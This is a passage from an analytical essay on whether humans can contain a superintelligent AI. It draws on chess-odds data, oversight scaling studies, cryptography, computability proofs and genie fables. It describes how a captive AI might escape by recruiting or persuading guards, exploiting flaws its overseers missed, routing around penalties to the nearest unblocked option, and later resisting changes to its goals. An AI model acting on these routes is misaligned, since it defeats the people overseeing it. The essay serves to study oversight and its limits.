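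Hawking's difficulty therefore depends on his being alone with the cat. With a telephone, he could call someone to help. This makes the example a better argument for containment than against worrying about superintelligence, since it suggests that a brilliant mind can be helpless if it can neither act nor recruit anyone who can. But containment is harder when a guard talks to the captive, because the guard is both the obstacle the captive must overcome and someone it could recruit.

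MIRI responds to the emu example by pointing to rats. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control, so MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more adaptive side. But rats are still plentiful, and the argument only applies if the encounters repeat. The Australians could try fences and bounties after their first attempt failed, but an overseer who notices a captive AI's first failed escape attempt can shut it down.

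### Chess without a queen

Chess, unlike the examples of cats and emus, can show how large an advantage the weaker side needs to make up for a given gap in ability. Players have measured differences in strength for decades, and a stronger player can give odds by starting without one or more pieces.

The usual measure is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

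expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points makes the power of ten equal to 0.1, so the stronger player expects 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 0.99.

A chess rating is meaningful only relative to the ratings of other players in the same pool of games. CCRL (2026), a rating list for chess programs, has the best at about 4,100 in a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. These programs earned their ratings by playing one another, so subtracting a human champion's rating from 4,100 would not give the true gap in skill.

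A 400-point lead is exactly equivalent to having ten times as many independent tries, according to *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how AI agents use computing power. Suppose two equally good writers enter a competition, one with a single story and the other with the best of ten. Each of the eleven stories is equally likely to be the best, so the second writer's chance of winning is ten in eleven, which is again 0.91. Every further tenfold increase in tries adds another 400 points. If Vinge's captive made a million tries for every one its masters made, it would have a lead of 2,400 points without being any cleverer, provided it could tell which try was best.

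Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program far stronger than any human, and volunteers have built versions of it that specialise in giving odds. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on home computers. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. The table adds results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Bullet gives each player about a minute for the whole game, blitz a few minutes, and classical an hour or more.

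| Leela starts without | Human side | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | Classical | Benjamin won 2, drew 5, lost 1 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Blitz | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| A rook | Strong club players and masters in Jerusalem | Classical | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
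| Its queen, while the human gives up a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Blitz | Xiong won 20–14 |
| Its queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet | Drawn match |

Xiong won in March 2026, earning a $300 prize for the first player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several other grandmasters had tried and failed. Weaker masters generally still lose at blitz at full queen odds.

The Elo formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. In Jerusalem, Leela played without a rook and scored 22 points out of 31 against opponents with an average rating of 2,166. That corresponds to a lead of 155 points, or a performance rating of 2,321. Against the top grandmasters at blitz, the same calculation gives 2,909. Leela moved at blitz speed in both cases, so only the humans had extra time in Jerusalem, and this seems to have lowered Leela's performance rating by almost 600 points. The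 comparison is rough, because the players were different and many of those in Jerusalem were improving teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength. Still, slowing things down is one of the few advantages an overseer can usually arrange.

Having time to think didn't make the games easy. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy score, an automatic measure of move quality, below 97 per cent, and some people lost with 90 to 92 per cent. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, the human's advantage in a typical loss shrinks gradually until a single serious error makes the game close.

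These results may overstate the machine's strength. Whittington (2026) argues in *Queen for Knight challenge* that blitz games prove little because people easily overlook things when rushed. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players who keep winning get bored and stop, while those who keep losing carry on, and that people copy Leela's fast pace even when they don't have to. Leela also loses quite easily when its handicap is large enough. One commenter there, who had played only about fifteen ordinary games of chess, needed around nine tries to beat it when it started without its bishops and knights.

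### Why the handicap fails

A chess player who is a rook ahead and plays well enough will win, however strong the opponent is. The chess engine Leela can win from a rook down only if its human opponent makes mistakes, which people do more often in positions that are hard to understand. Likewise, a container for a superintelligent AI may be sound in theory but still depend on its operators getting almost everything right for years.

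Strength at ordinary chess isn't enough to exploit this. Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the volunteers train the odds versions on several hundred thousand games against programs that imitate human players. In their tests, these versions are far better at giving odds than any normal engine. A normal engine picks its moves to hold up against the best replies, and against those replies a side missing a rook loses. So knowledge of the weaker side's habits can matter more than extra skill at the game, and an overseer who measured only a captive's general ability could miss that knowledge.

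The head start that a human needs to be safe against a chess machine has also changed. Until recently, most chess players would have said that a master with an extra rook and plenty of time was sure to beat any machine. They were judging from the machines of the day, and they turned out to be wrong even though the rules of chess had stayed the same.

Chess is nevertheless much tidier than containment:

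- Both players know the rules, which never change, and the website rejects an illegal move. A captive might find an action that its overseers' rules don't mention.
- Neither player can recruit helpers. Leela can't hire someone to distract Nakamura or offer him a share of the prize money.
- The players agree on the handicap and can see every piece that is missing. Overseers may be wrong about what their captive lacks.

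The first two make real containment harder than chess. The third could help either side, since a captive can also be mistaken about its overseers, who don't have to reveal all their safeguards. Overseers also have an advantage that chess players lack, since a draw is as good as a win if it keeps the captive in. The humans in Jerusalem avoided defeat in 13 of their 31 games with an extra rook. In Kaufman's discussion thread, an amateur who tried to block the position and then shuffle pieces back and forth drew five of fourteen games at rook odds. But the player lost the other nine, and overseers may not get another chance after one loss.

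### A weaker overseer and a stronger captive

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role and compared both ratings with its general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

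They then estimated how well oversight would work in a chain. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on. Oversight has to succeed at every step. The table gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, using the number of steps that gave the best chance of success.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
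|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an escape in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In all four games, success generally falls as the gap grows beyond 400 points.

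These figures come from lines fitted to the results of simplified games, so they should not be read as the chances of containing a real AI. Engels and colleagues point out that playing the part of an escaping AI is quite different from escaping. The models were also acting on instructions and date from early 2025 or before. The study does show that the same gap in general ability matters much more in some tasks than in others. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly any better at defeating oversight. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the side hiding the fault more than it helped the overseer, mainly because more capable models more often produced a fault that worked. Overseers who can choose the task should choose one where their own ability affects the outcome much more than the contained AI's does.

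In some tasks, extra ability eventually stops helping. A superintelligence can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Engels and colleagues also tested a game in which players take turns counting towards 21, one to four numbers at a time. Once models were capable enough to find the best strategy, more capable ones did no better.

Small risks also add up over many rounds of oversight, just as a guard who might give in during any one conversation is more likely to give in over many. If each round has a 1 per cent chance of permanent failure, the chance of having kept control falls to a half after 69 rounds. An expected score of 0.99 would be excellent in chess, but the same reliability is too low for a lock that people test every day.

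### Physics, secrets and unsolved problems

In noughts and crosses, the weaker player can always force a draw, whereas in chess, giving the weaker player an extra rook only makes it harder for the stronger player to win. Real constraints also differ in how well they hold against greater intelligence. Some follow from the laws of physics, some from the captive's lack of information, and others exist only because no one has found a way round them.

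Greater intelligence can't overcome physical laws. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire by fusing nitrogen nuclei. They calculated, with a satisfactory margin of safety, that it would not, and greater intelligence could not have made the nitrogen fuse. Cegłowski attributes their confidence to how well they understood the relevant laws. A program can't run without electricity or send a signal where nothing can carry one. Knowledge is also not enough without tools. Cegłowski thinks the world's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip.

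Physics guarantees less than people tend to assume, though. A concrete wall that stops a person may still let a radio signal through, so overseers who rely on a physical limit have to know every route it needs to cover. They should also be careful not to mistake the best performance seen so far for a physical law. Cegłowski himself remarks that someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster, and then describes a motorcycle.

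Missing information can be just as firm a barrier. If someone tosses a coin in another room, no amount of thinking will reveal how it landed. Overseers can use this by locking a door with a random 128-bit code. Nothing the captive has seen depends on the code, so it can only guess. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible codes, and at a trillion guesses a second, finding the right one would take about five billion billion years on average.

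That protection lasts only while the information really is missing. People can't normally tell someone's heart rate by looking at their face on a webcam, but MIRI notes that software can, because the video records slight changes in colour. As with the falling apple, a captive can't extract information that isn't in its data, but its overseers may not know everything the data reveal. Somebody also has to know the door code, and the captive might persuade that person to reveal it.

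Encryption shows how easily people can mistake an unsolved problem for one of these firmer limits. In the RSA system, anyone may see the public key, a very large number made by multiplying two primes, and whoever finds the primes can read the messages. MIRI says that all the computing power in the universe could not break a 2,048-bit RSA key by brute force, but that physical limit applies only to brute force. The public key contains enough information to determine the primes, and nobody has proved that finding them must take an impractical amount of work. A large enough quantum computer could find them with a method known since the 1990s. By contrast, if a message is encrypted with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once, the encrypted text reveals nothing about the content except perhaps its length, so no method could recover the message from that text alone.

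Most constraints that would hold a superintelligence in practice are more like RSA, or an extra rook in chess, than the coin in the other room. Software without a proof of its security, a guard's ability to spot a trick, and the difficulty of understanding human beings have so far held against the minds that have tried to overcome them. They are still worth having, because they can delay a captive AI and may well stop one that is only moderately more capable than its overseers. But the evidence for each is that past attempts to overcome it failed, and that evidence becomes weaker whenever a more capable AI arrives.

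A container meant to hold a captive far more intelligent than its keepers would therefore have to rely on physical limits and on secrets the captive cannot learn, and as little as possible on the keepers' skill. Even a power switch only partly meets this standard, because cutting the power is physically certain to stop the program, but somebody still has to decide to cut it.

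## Can designers rule out every way around their rules?

A wall or a secret code protects an overseer only if there is no way around it. Designers often conclude that there is none because they have tried to think of one and failed. Their failure is evidence that the barrier is secure only if they would probably have found a way around it had one existed.

### Locks that their designers can't open

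Security engineers distrust the premise that designers can rule out every way around their rules. In *Schneier's Law*, Bruce Schneier writes that anyone, from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that they can't break themselves. He quotes Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, who remarked in 1864 that people with even a moderate knowledge of deciphering were strongly convinced they could make a cipher nobody else could read. Schneier is bothered less by their confidence than by their reason for it, which is that they take their own failure to break the cipher as a sign that nobody can.

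Failing to find a flaw is stronger evidence that none exists when the searcher is good at finding them. Suppose a new lock has a 50 per cent chance of having a flaw. If an expert who would find a flaw nine times out of ten finds none, that chance falls to about 9 per cent. If the searcher would find a flaw only one time in ten, it falls only to about 47 per cent. This is why Schneier asks what designers have broken before he trusts their designs.

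In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client with no training in cryptography who designed his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client repaired it and sent it back, and the company broke it again in two days. The repaired version presumably looked sound to the client, who had fixed every fault he knew about.

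Designers also get little warning that they are wrong. *The Cult of Schneier* (Schneier, 2009) points out that a surgeon who learned to operate from a book finds out when the patient dies, but an insecure cipher works until somebody breaks it. A container for an AI could likewise show no sign of a flaw until it failed.

Cryptographers look for flaws in a design by having the best people in the field attack it for years. This works well when later attackers are about as good as the testers, but less well against a superintelligence. Human testers might find nine in ten of the flaws that a human prisoner could use, but very few of those that only a superintelligence could use.

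Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue about this as a quiz show on what a superintelligence could do. A sceptical contestant keeps ruling out feats that human researchers have already achieved. Readers can answer before the host does and count their own mistakes, which makes the dialogue more effective than a list of the same feats.

But the host picked questions with surprising answers and left out the many failed ideas for defeating a lock, so the sceptic's poor score doesn't measure how often such ideas work. The dialogue is a good reason not to dismiss a feat just because it sounds absurd, but it doesn't show that any particular lock will fail.

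The other contestant, an expert, doesn't believe that a superintelligence could do everything. When the host asks whether one could cross astronomical distances much faster than light, the expert says no, and the host agrees. Physics seems to forbid it, and the expert argues that if anyone in the universe could travel that fast, they would have filled the sky by now. Several readers doubted this argument, which fails if life is extremely rare. But the expert at least has a positive reason to think something is impossible, while the sceptic has only failed to imagine how it could be done.

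### Options nobody can list

A designer might try to list everything a captive AI could do and block each item. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when its overseers can't make such a list because they can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. The term comes from *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an essay on Arbital, a website that explained AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue what people intend. "Containing" here means grasping all of an agent's options, so an agent could be uncontainable in this sense and still be securely confined.

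Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on who is watching and where it can act. A novice can't imagine every move a strong chess program might make, but knows that it won't tip the board over. In noughts and crosses, anyone who has learned the basic strategies can follow every possible game. An agent doesn't have to be cleverer than its overseers to be uncontainable. A program that is worse than people at most things may still surprise them, because it looks for solutions where they seldom look.

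An agent's actions are even harder to predict when it is better at the task than the person predicting them. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves. But a novice can predict the result without predicting a single move. Similarly, an overseer would like to know that the captive will stay in, whatever it tries. That doesn't require a complete list of its options, just as we can know that even numbers never add up to an odd number without listing them all.

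Yudkowsky also describes a stronger kind of uncontainability, in which the overseers would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. An eleventh-century householder who wanted a cooler house could have understood a plan to bring in cold water from the river. The same person could have studied a drawing of an air conditioner without seeing why it would cool anything, because nobody then knew the relevant facts about pressure, temperature and electricity. The householder could have learned these facts from a teacher, unlike ants, which lack the needed concepts. But reviewing each plan before approving it does not protect an overseer if the plan's danger depends on facts that only the captive knows.

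How far this applies to us is uncertain, and *strong uncontainability*, a companion essay, gives arguments on both sides. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated twentieth-century technology, even though they had the same kind of brains as people in the twentieth, so it would be surprising if ours were the first generation with no important gaps in its knowledge. Human psychology looks especially rich in undiscovered possibilities. Chemistry looks much less so, because chemists understand ordinary reactions well enough to say that no mind could use them to turn lead into gold.

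The essay raises the question of whether overseers could confine an AI to a set of options too small and simple to contain anything interesting. It leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence in such a sandbox, under the best conditions, would be nearer 20 or 80 per cent. Even 80 per cent would be poor odds for containment that has only one chance to work.

### The closest option still open

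When designers can't list every bad option in advance, they may forbid the bad ones as they notice them. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this tends to fail. If a machine chooses whichever option scores highest by its own criterion, and somebody blocks that option, the machine will choose the next best. That option is often very similar to the blocked one, since it scores highly for the same reasons.

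The essay's example is a machine whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As its programmers make it more capable, it finds new ways to make people happy, and the programmers put a 100-point penalty on each one they dislike.

| What the programmers penalise | What the machine plans next |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| Giving them any drug on the official list | Inventing a drug that isn't on the list |
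| Giving people any mind-altering drug by force | Building a separate machine to give them heroin |
| Having any machine do this | Paying humans to do it |
| Giving such drugs to anyone without consent | Advertising heroin so that people choose to take it |
| Persuading people to take drugs | Taking out the rubbish again |

The last row looks like success. The machine behaves excellently because it can't think of any more bad options, and the programmers may well stop looking for them. It then becomes more capable and notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates. By then, the programmers can no longer change its goal against its will. Up to this point, the example assumes favourable conditions for the programmers, who see each plan before the machine acts and are allowed to edit its goal.

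If U is the score the machine gives an option and P is the new penalty, the machine now maximises U − P. The penalty changes the score only for the options it describes, so an option that differs from the forbidden one in some detail the programmers didn't think to mention keeps its original score.

According to Arbital, this pattern is likely when the machine searches for options by their results, the world it acts in is too complicated for anyone to check all the neighbours of a forbidden option, and the overseers cannot say exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, someone who forbids the centre square can examine the other eight and confirm that none works in the same way. Chess is too large for that, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't need a series of patches to tell a chess program what counts as winning.

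People do the same when they expect no penalty for following the letter of a law but ignoring its spirit. When a government outlaws a profitable scheme, businesses often replace it with one that barely complies with the new rule.

Arbital suggests listing what the AI may do instead of what it may not. Designers will overlook some options either way, but with a list of permissions the AI is barred from whatever they missed, so their oversights make it less useful rather than unsafe. The list can still fail if its entries are broad. For example, permission to "give advice on engineering" would cover the advice that frees Vinge's captive from its house.

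In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of this but thought no sensible person would build a machine to maximise something and then exclude bad results with makeshift penalties, because that design looks doomed. On this view, the problem is a reason to choose another kind of design, not a difficulty that every AI project will face. The reply was that other designs would probably also end up searching a rich space for the best option once somebody filled in the details.

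Developers of current AI models don't normally write down a list of scores and penalties as in the example, so Christiano's objection has some force. But they do find particular kinds of bad behaviour and train against them. If a model learns the general point, it will avoid similar cases as well. If it learns only to avoid the cases it was corrected on, designers are back to having to anticipate every way around their rules. Good behaviour on the corrected cases wouldn't show which lesson the model had learned.

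### What contracts leave out

Economists have studied the problem of unlisted cases in contracts. A couple hiring a wedding caterer will agree on the menu, date and price, but they probably won't decide in advance what the caterer should do if the fish smells odd that morning. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation and writing them all down would cost too much.

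Contracts work anyway because custom and law fill the gaps in the text. Almost any caterer would throw the fish away without looking for a clause about it. If one served it, a court could find that the contract implied a promise of edible food.

An AI that follows a list of rules has no such help unless somebody provides it. Some researchers have therefore proposed building AI that can infer missing rules from the surrounding norms, as people do with contracts. This seems more promising than a longer list, but an AI might know what the couple would want and not be motivated to provide it. Courts partly solve this problem with caterers by making them pay damages after the harm is done, which caterers want to avoid. But a court could do little about a superintelligence that had already escaped, and would struggle to judge conduct that no human witness could explain.

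### A proof that no perfect checker exists

Designers could replace lists with a program that works out whether any other program will do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove that no such program can be right every time. Their proof relies on a result Alan Turing published in the 1930s about the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will stop or run for ever.

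Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will stop. If such a perfect predictor existed, we could write a contrary program that takes the code of any program and uses the predictor to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own code. The contrary program would then run for ever if the predictor outputs "stops", and stop if it outputs "runs for ever". Given its own code, the contrary program would do the opposite of what the predictor outputs, so the predictor can't be perfect.

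Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm as follows.

1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists. It takes any program and input, always finishes, and says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program that runs T on I and, when T has finished, does something harmful.
3. Running T harms nobody by itself, because it has no contact with the outside world. The new program is therefore harmful if T stops and harmless if T runs for ever.
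4. So the harm-checker's verdict on the new program also reveals whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and I, which would make the harm-checker a perfect predictor for the halting problem. No such predictor can exist, so the harm-checker can't exist either.

To extend this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program an ordinary computer can, and that it can perform at least one harmful operation. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. It follows that no single procedure can contain every such machine.

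The proof is sound, but it defines containment much more strictly than people usually do. A steel box that never lets anything out would not meet this definition, because it also stops harmless actions. The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, so it also applies to the programs on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but say that computability theory can't settle the question.

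### Refusing what nobody can prove safe

A container can let through only the programs it can prove safe and refuse the rest, so it doesn't have to judge every program correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in practice people would have to accept some error rate, however small, when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But designers can build the container so that its only errors are refusals of harmless programs.

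In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out what a gatekeeper can achieve when an AI assistant writes small programs and the gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. If the rule is never to open a safe, anyone who runs a bad program for long enough will see it open the safe, but no amount of watching can prove that a program never will.

Pérez-Acle's example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote, there is no such number, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have checked numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, so the program would pass any test of reasonable length, but no gatekeeper could prove it safe without proving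 the conjecture. A cautious gatekeeper would refuse the program, and nobody would lose anything they need.

Engineers already use several methods that avoid the need for a perfect checker, and Pérez-Acle describes what each does instead.

| Method | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier for operating-system extensions | Admits an extension only if it can prove the extension safe | Some safe extensions don't get in |
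| Proof-carrying code | Admits a program only if a checkable proof of safety comes with it | Safe programs without a proof don't get in |
| Computing budget | Limits how much computation a program may do | Longer computations can't finish |
| Runtime monitor | Blocks a forbidden operation when a program attempts it | Nobody gets a verdict in advance |

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) treats such trade-offs as unavoidable. It argues that each containment method gives up either the generality of the system, a limit on how long checking takes, or an exact guarantee. It also argues that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which would be a serious limitation for an AI that keeps learning.

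A runtime monitor can only block operations it can recognise. Opening a safe is easy to recognise, but harm usually isn't. For example, when a captive gives its masters harmful advice, the only operation it performs is sending text.

Cautious methods also vary greatly in how many safe programs they reject. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple programming language, and methods that never wrongly approve anything could certify 98.2 per cent of them as safe. A cruder method approved only models containing no forbidden operation at all. The share of safe models it approved fell as the models grew, from 71.9 per cent with three internal states to 47.3 per cent with five.

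### Proofs about particular programs

Turing's result rules out any single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about individual programs. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard this can be with busy beavers, very small programs that run for a long time or write as many symbols as possible before they stop. The longest-running six-state machine they knew of took more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps to stop, so waiting to see whether such a machine stops is hopeless. No single program can find the longest running time for every number of states. In 2021 even the five-state case was unsolved, because experts believed that about 40 machines would run for ever but could not prove it.

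Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled that case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq. The longest run of any five-state machine that stops is 47,176,870 steps. This was the first new Busy Beaver value in more than 40 years. It shows that people can solve particular cases of a problem that is unsolvable in general, but that even tiny programs can take decades to analyze.

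No fixed method of proof can certify every behaviour that complies with the rules. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) proves that every sound verifier, meaning one that never makes a false claim, has a level of complexity above which it can't certify behaviour even if that behaviour complies. Separate proofs for individual cases remain possible. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a program that a given verifier can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does the forbidden thing only if it finds one. A sound verifier can't issue that certificate, so the program never misbehaves, but the verifier can never approve it.

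Engineers can verify software for scheduling trains, but Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted methods will help much with a superintelligence. They think a system restricted enough to verify couldn't handle the problems people want a superintelligence for, such as epidemics and climate change. This argument about usefulness is strongest if overseers have to verify the superintelligence itself. They could instead act only on output they can check, as with the captive in Vinge's house, although this wouldn't help with a plan for ending an epidemic.

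Another possibility is to build the AI from parts with proven properties. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They show that people could still construct a family of provably aligned models from a finite set of proven operations, and they want every such model to be guaranteed to stop. The difficulty would then be defining alignment precisely enough to prove it, and making a very capable AI from those operations.

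### Finite machines

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, but a real computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without outside input, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. In principle, somebody could run any program for that long and see whether it ever does the forbidden thing.

This doesn't help in practice, because a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is right about every program, however clever, must take about as long on some programs as running them would.

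The proof uses another contrary program, which runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. A checker that answers within the time limit is therefore wrong about that program. Pérez-Acle tried this with eight checkers and eight time limits. The checker that ran each program for the full time limit was right every time, and the seven faster ones were each wrong about their own contrary program every time.

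Ordinary programs were much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs at the greatest length, but a test of 64 steps missed just two unsafe programs at any length, and a test of 128 steps missed none. So the theorem gives little reason to worry about programs that nobody designed to fool the checker. But a hostile superintelligence might design programs to do that, and its overseers would be safer refusing code they can't follow than relying on a fast test.

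### When the machine isn't the one in the proof

Even a correct proof of safety applies to a real machine only as far as the machine matches the description used in the proof. The proof that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, for example, is correct but assumes a flat surface. Someone who travels from the North Pole to the equator, goes a quarter of the way round the world along it and returns to the pole traces a triangle on the Earth's curved surface with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees.

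The quiz-show contestants disagree about a case of this kind. The host describes a program that contains a superintelligence, and a flawless proof that the program never writes to a certain part of the computer's memory. The proof covers the whole computer, down to the layout of its transistors. The sceptic says the superintelligence can't break the rule, because not even a superintelligence can violate mathematics. The expert says it can, because the proof assumes that the transistors behave normally, and real transistors sometimes don't.

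Yudkowsky makes the same qualification about noughts and crosses. A program that plays the game runs on a physical computer in a room with people in it, so it can do more than mark the nine squares.

Overseers can reduce this risk by testing whether the hardware behaves as the proof assumes and by adding safeguards that depend on different assumptions, so that one mistake doesn't defeat them all. The proof is still worth having because it replaces an endless list of things the program might do with a much shorter list of things that have to be true of the machine. But the overseers have to write the shorter list themselves, and they may leave out something nobody thought of.

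## Does a capable AI behave like a genie?

Designers write rules to stop a program from doing things they don't want, but a program can also do harm by doing exactly what somebody asked for. The prisoner analogy leaves this out because a prisoner works against the guards, who succeed by stopping him. The genie of the three wishes works for the person in charge and causes damage by granting the wishes.

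A genie is harder to watch than a prisoner. Guards can look for signs that a prisoner is plotting, such as a missing tool or a loosened bar. A genie has nothing to plot, so an overseer who looks only for disobedience won't find any.

### Wiener's fables

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, used both kinds of story in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He mentions the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who unseals a jar and releases a captive genie sworn to kill him. He also retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a magic paw to wish for £200. An official from his son's factory then arrives to tell him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation.

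In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener says that magic in tales like the genie's is "singularly literal-minded". It grants what people ask for rather than what they intend, and he expected learning machines to do the same. An army's machine might win a war game by exterminating the army's own side, unless someone had included survival in the definition of victory.

Taking instructions literally isn't enough to cause a disaster, because people usually compare partial results with what they had in mind and make corrections. Wiener worried about machines that act too fast for this, or that nobody can inspect until they have finished. In his example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum production bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. An off switch wouldn't have saved him, because he didn't know in time that he needed to use it.

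Wiener also doubted that a servant would stay obedient if it became much more capable. Slaveholders wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, and he thought no slave could be completely both. A clever Greek slave must often have directed his Roman master. A genie that understands much more than its owner could similarly influence the owner, even in which wishes the owner makes.

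### Getting someone out of a burning building

In 2007, Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, removed the genie's mind from the story altogether. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and can't go in. You have a device called an Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until an outcome you have chosen occurs. It has no intentions, good or bad. It only changes the odds:

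new probability of an outcome ∝ p × (1 − r)

where p is the outcome's ordinary probability and r is the chance that the pump resets time if it happens. If the pump resets 99 per cent of the times a fair coin lands heads and 1 per cent of the times it lands tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

The pump doesn't understand English. You identify your mother with a photograph and set the pump to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. Adding one condition at a time then produces a series like this:

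1. She must be far from the centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.
2. The building must not fly apart. She falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.
3. She must be outside the building's boundaries. The walls crumble, so there are no boundaries, or a rescue worker carries out her body after the fire.
4. She must be alive. She survives with terrible burns.
5. She must be unhurt. A giant purple monster carries her out and leaves her traumatised.
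6. She must be calm. A wormhole drops her on a desert island, far from everyone she knows.
7. She must still have her family and friends. Somebody else dies in her place.

Only the first two happen in Yudkowsky's story. The others are outcomes he rules out or ranks to show how many things the wisher cares about. Each new condition records a judgement the wisher would have made at once on seeing the result. A human rescuer wouldn't need to hear any of these conditions, because it wouldn't occur to them to blow up the building. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality".

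The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, which is meant to prevent any outcome the user would regret. The pump makes futures in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely. In the story, a burning beam falls on the user before they can reach it. Any signal of approval or regret can fail in this way if a machine can affect the people who give it.

The outcome in this example depends on how strongly the pump favours distance, as well as on what the wish leaves out. Suppose firefighters ordinarily have a 10 per cent chance of saving your mother, and a gas explosion has a one in a million chance. If the pump resets 99 per cent of the futures with a rescue and none of those with an explosion, a rescue is still a thousand times more likely than an explosion. If it keeps only one in a hundred million of the rescues and still resets none of the explosions, an explosion becomes a thousand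 times more likely than a rescue. A badly worded wish can therefore be fairly safe with a weak pump and deadly with a strong one. A language model that mostly imitates how people do a task is probably closer to the weak pump, and training that rewards it only for results probably moves it towards the strong one.

Yudkowsky's conclusion also seems too strong for small tasks. A firefighter can save your mother without sharing your taste in music or your views on justice. Sharing the concerns that matter in a fire is enough when the firefighter has only a ladder and a hose. The conclusion is more plausible for a very powerful genie granting a wish that will take decades to carry out, because nobody could say in advance which human concerns the work would affect.

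### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses "genie" for one of several kinds of superintelligence. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on an open-ended mandate, such as improving human health, without waiting for orders.

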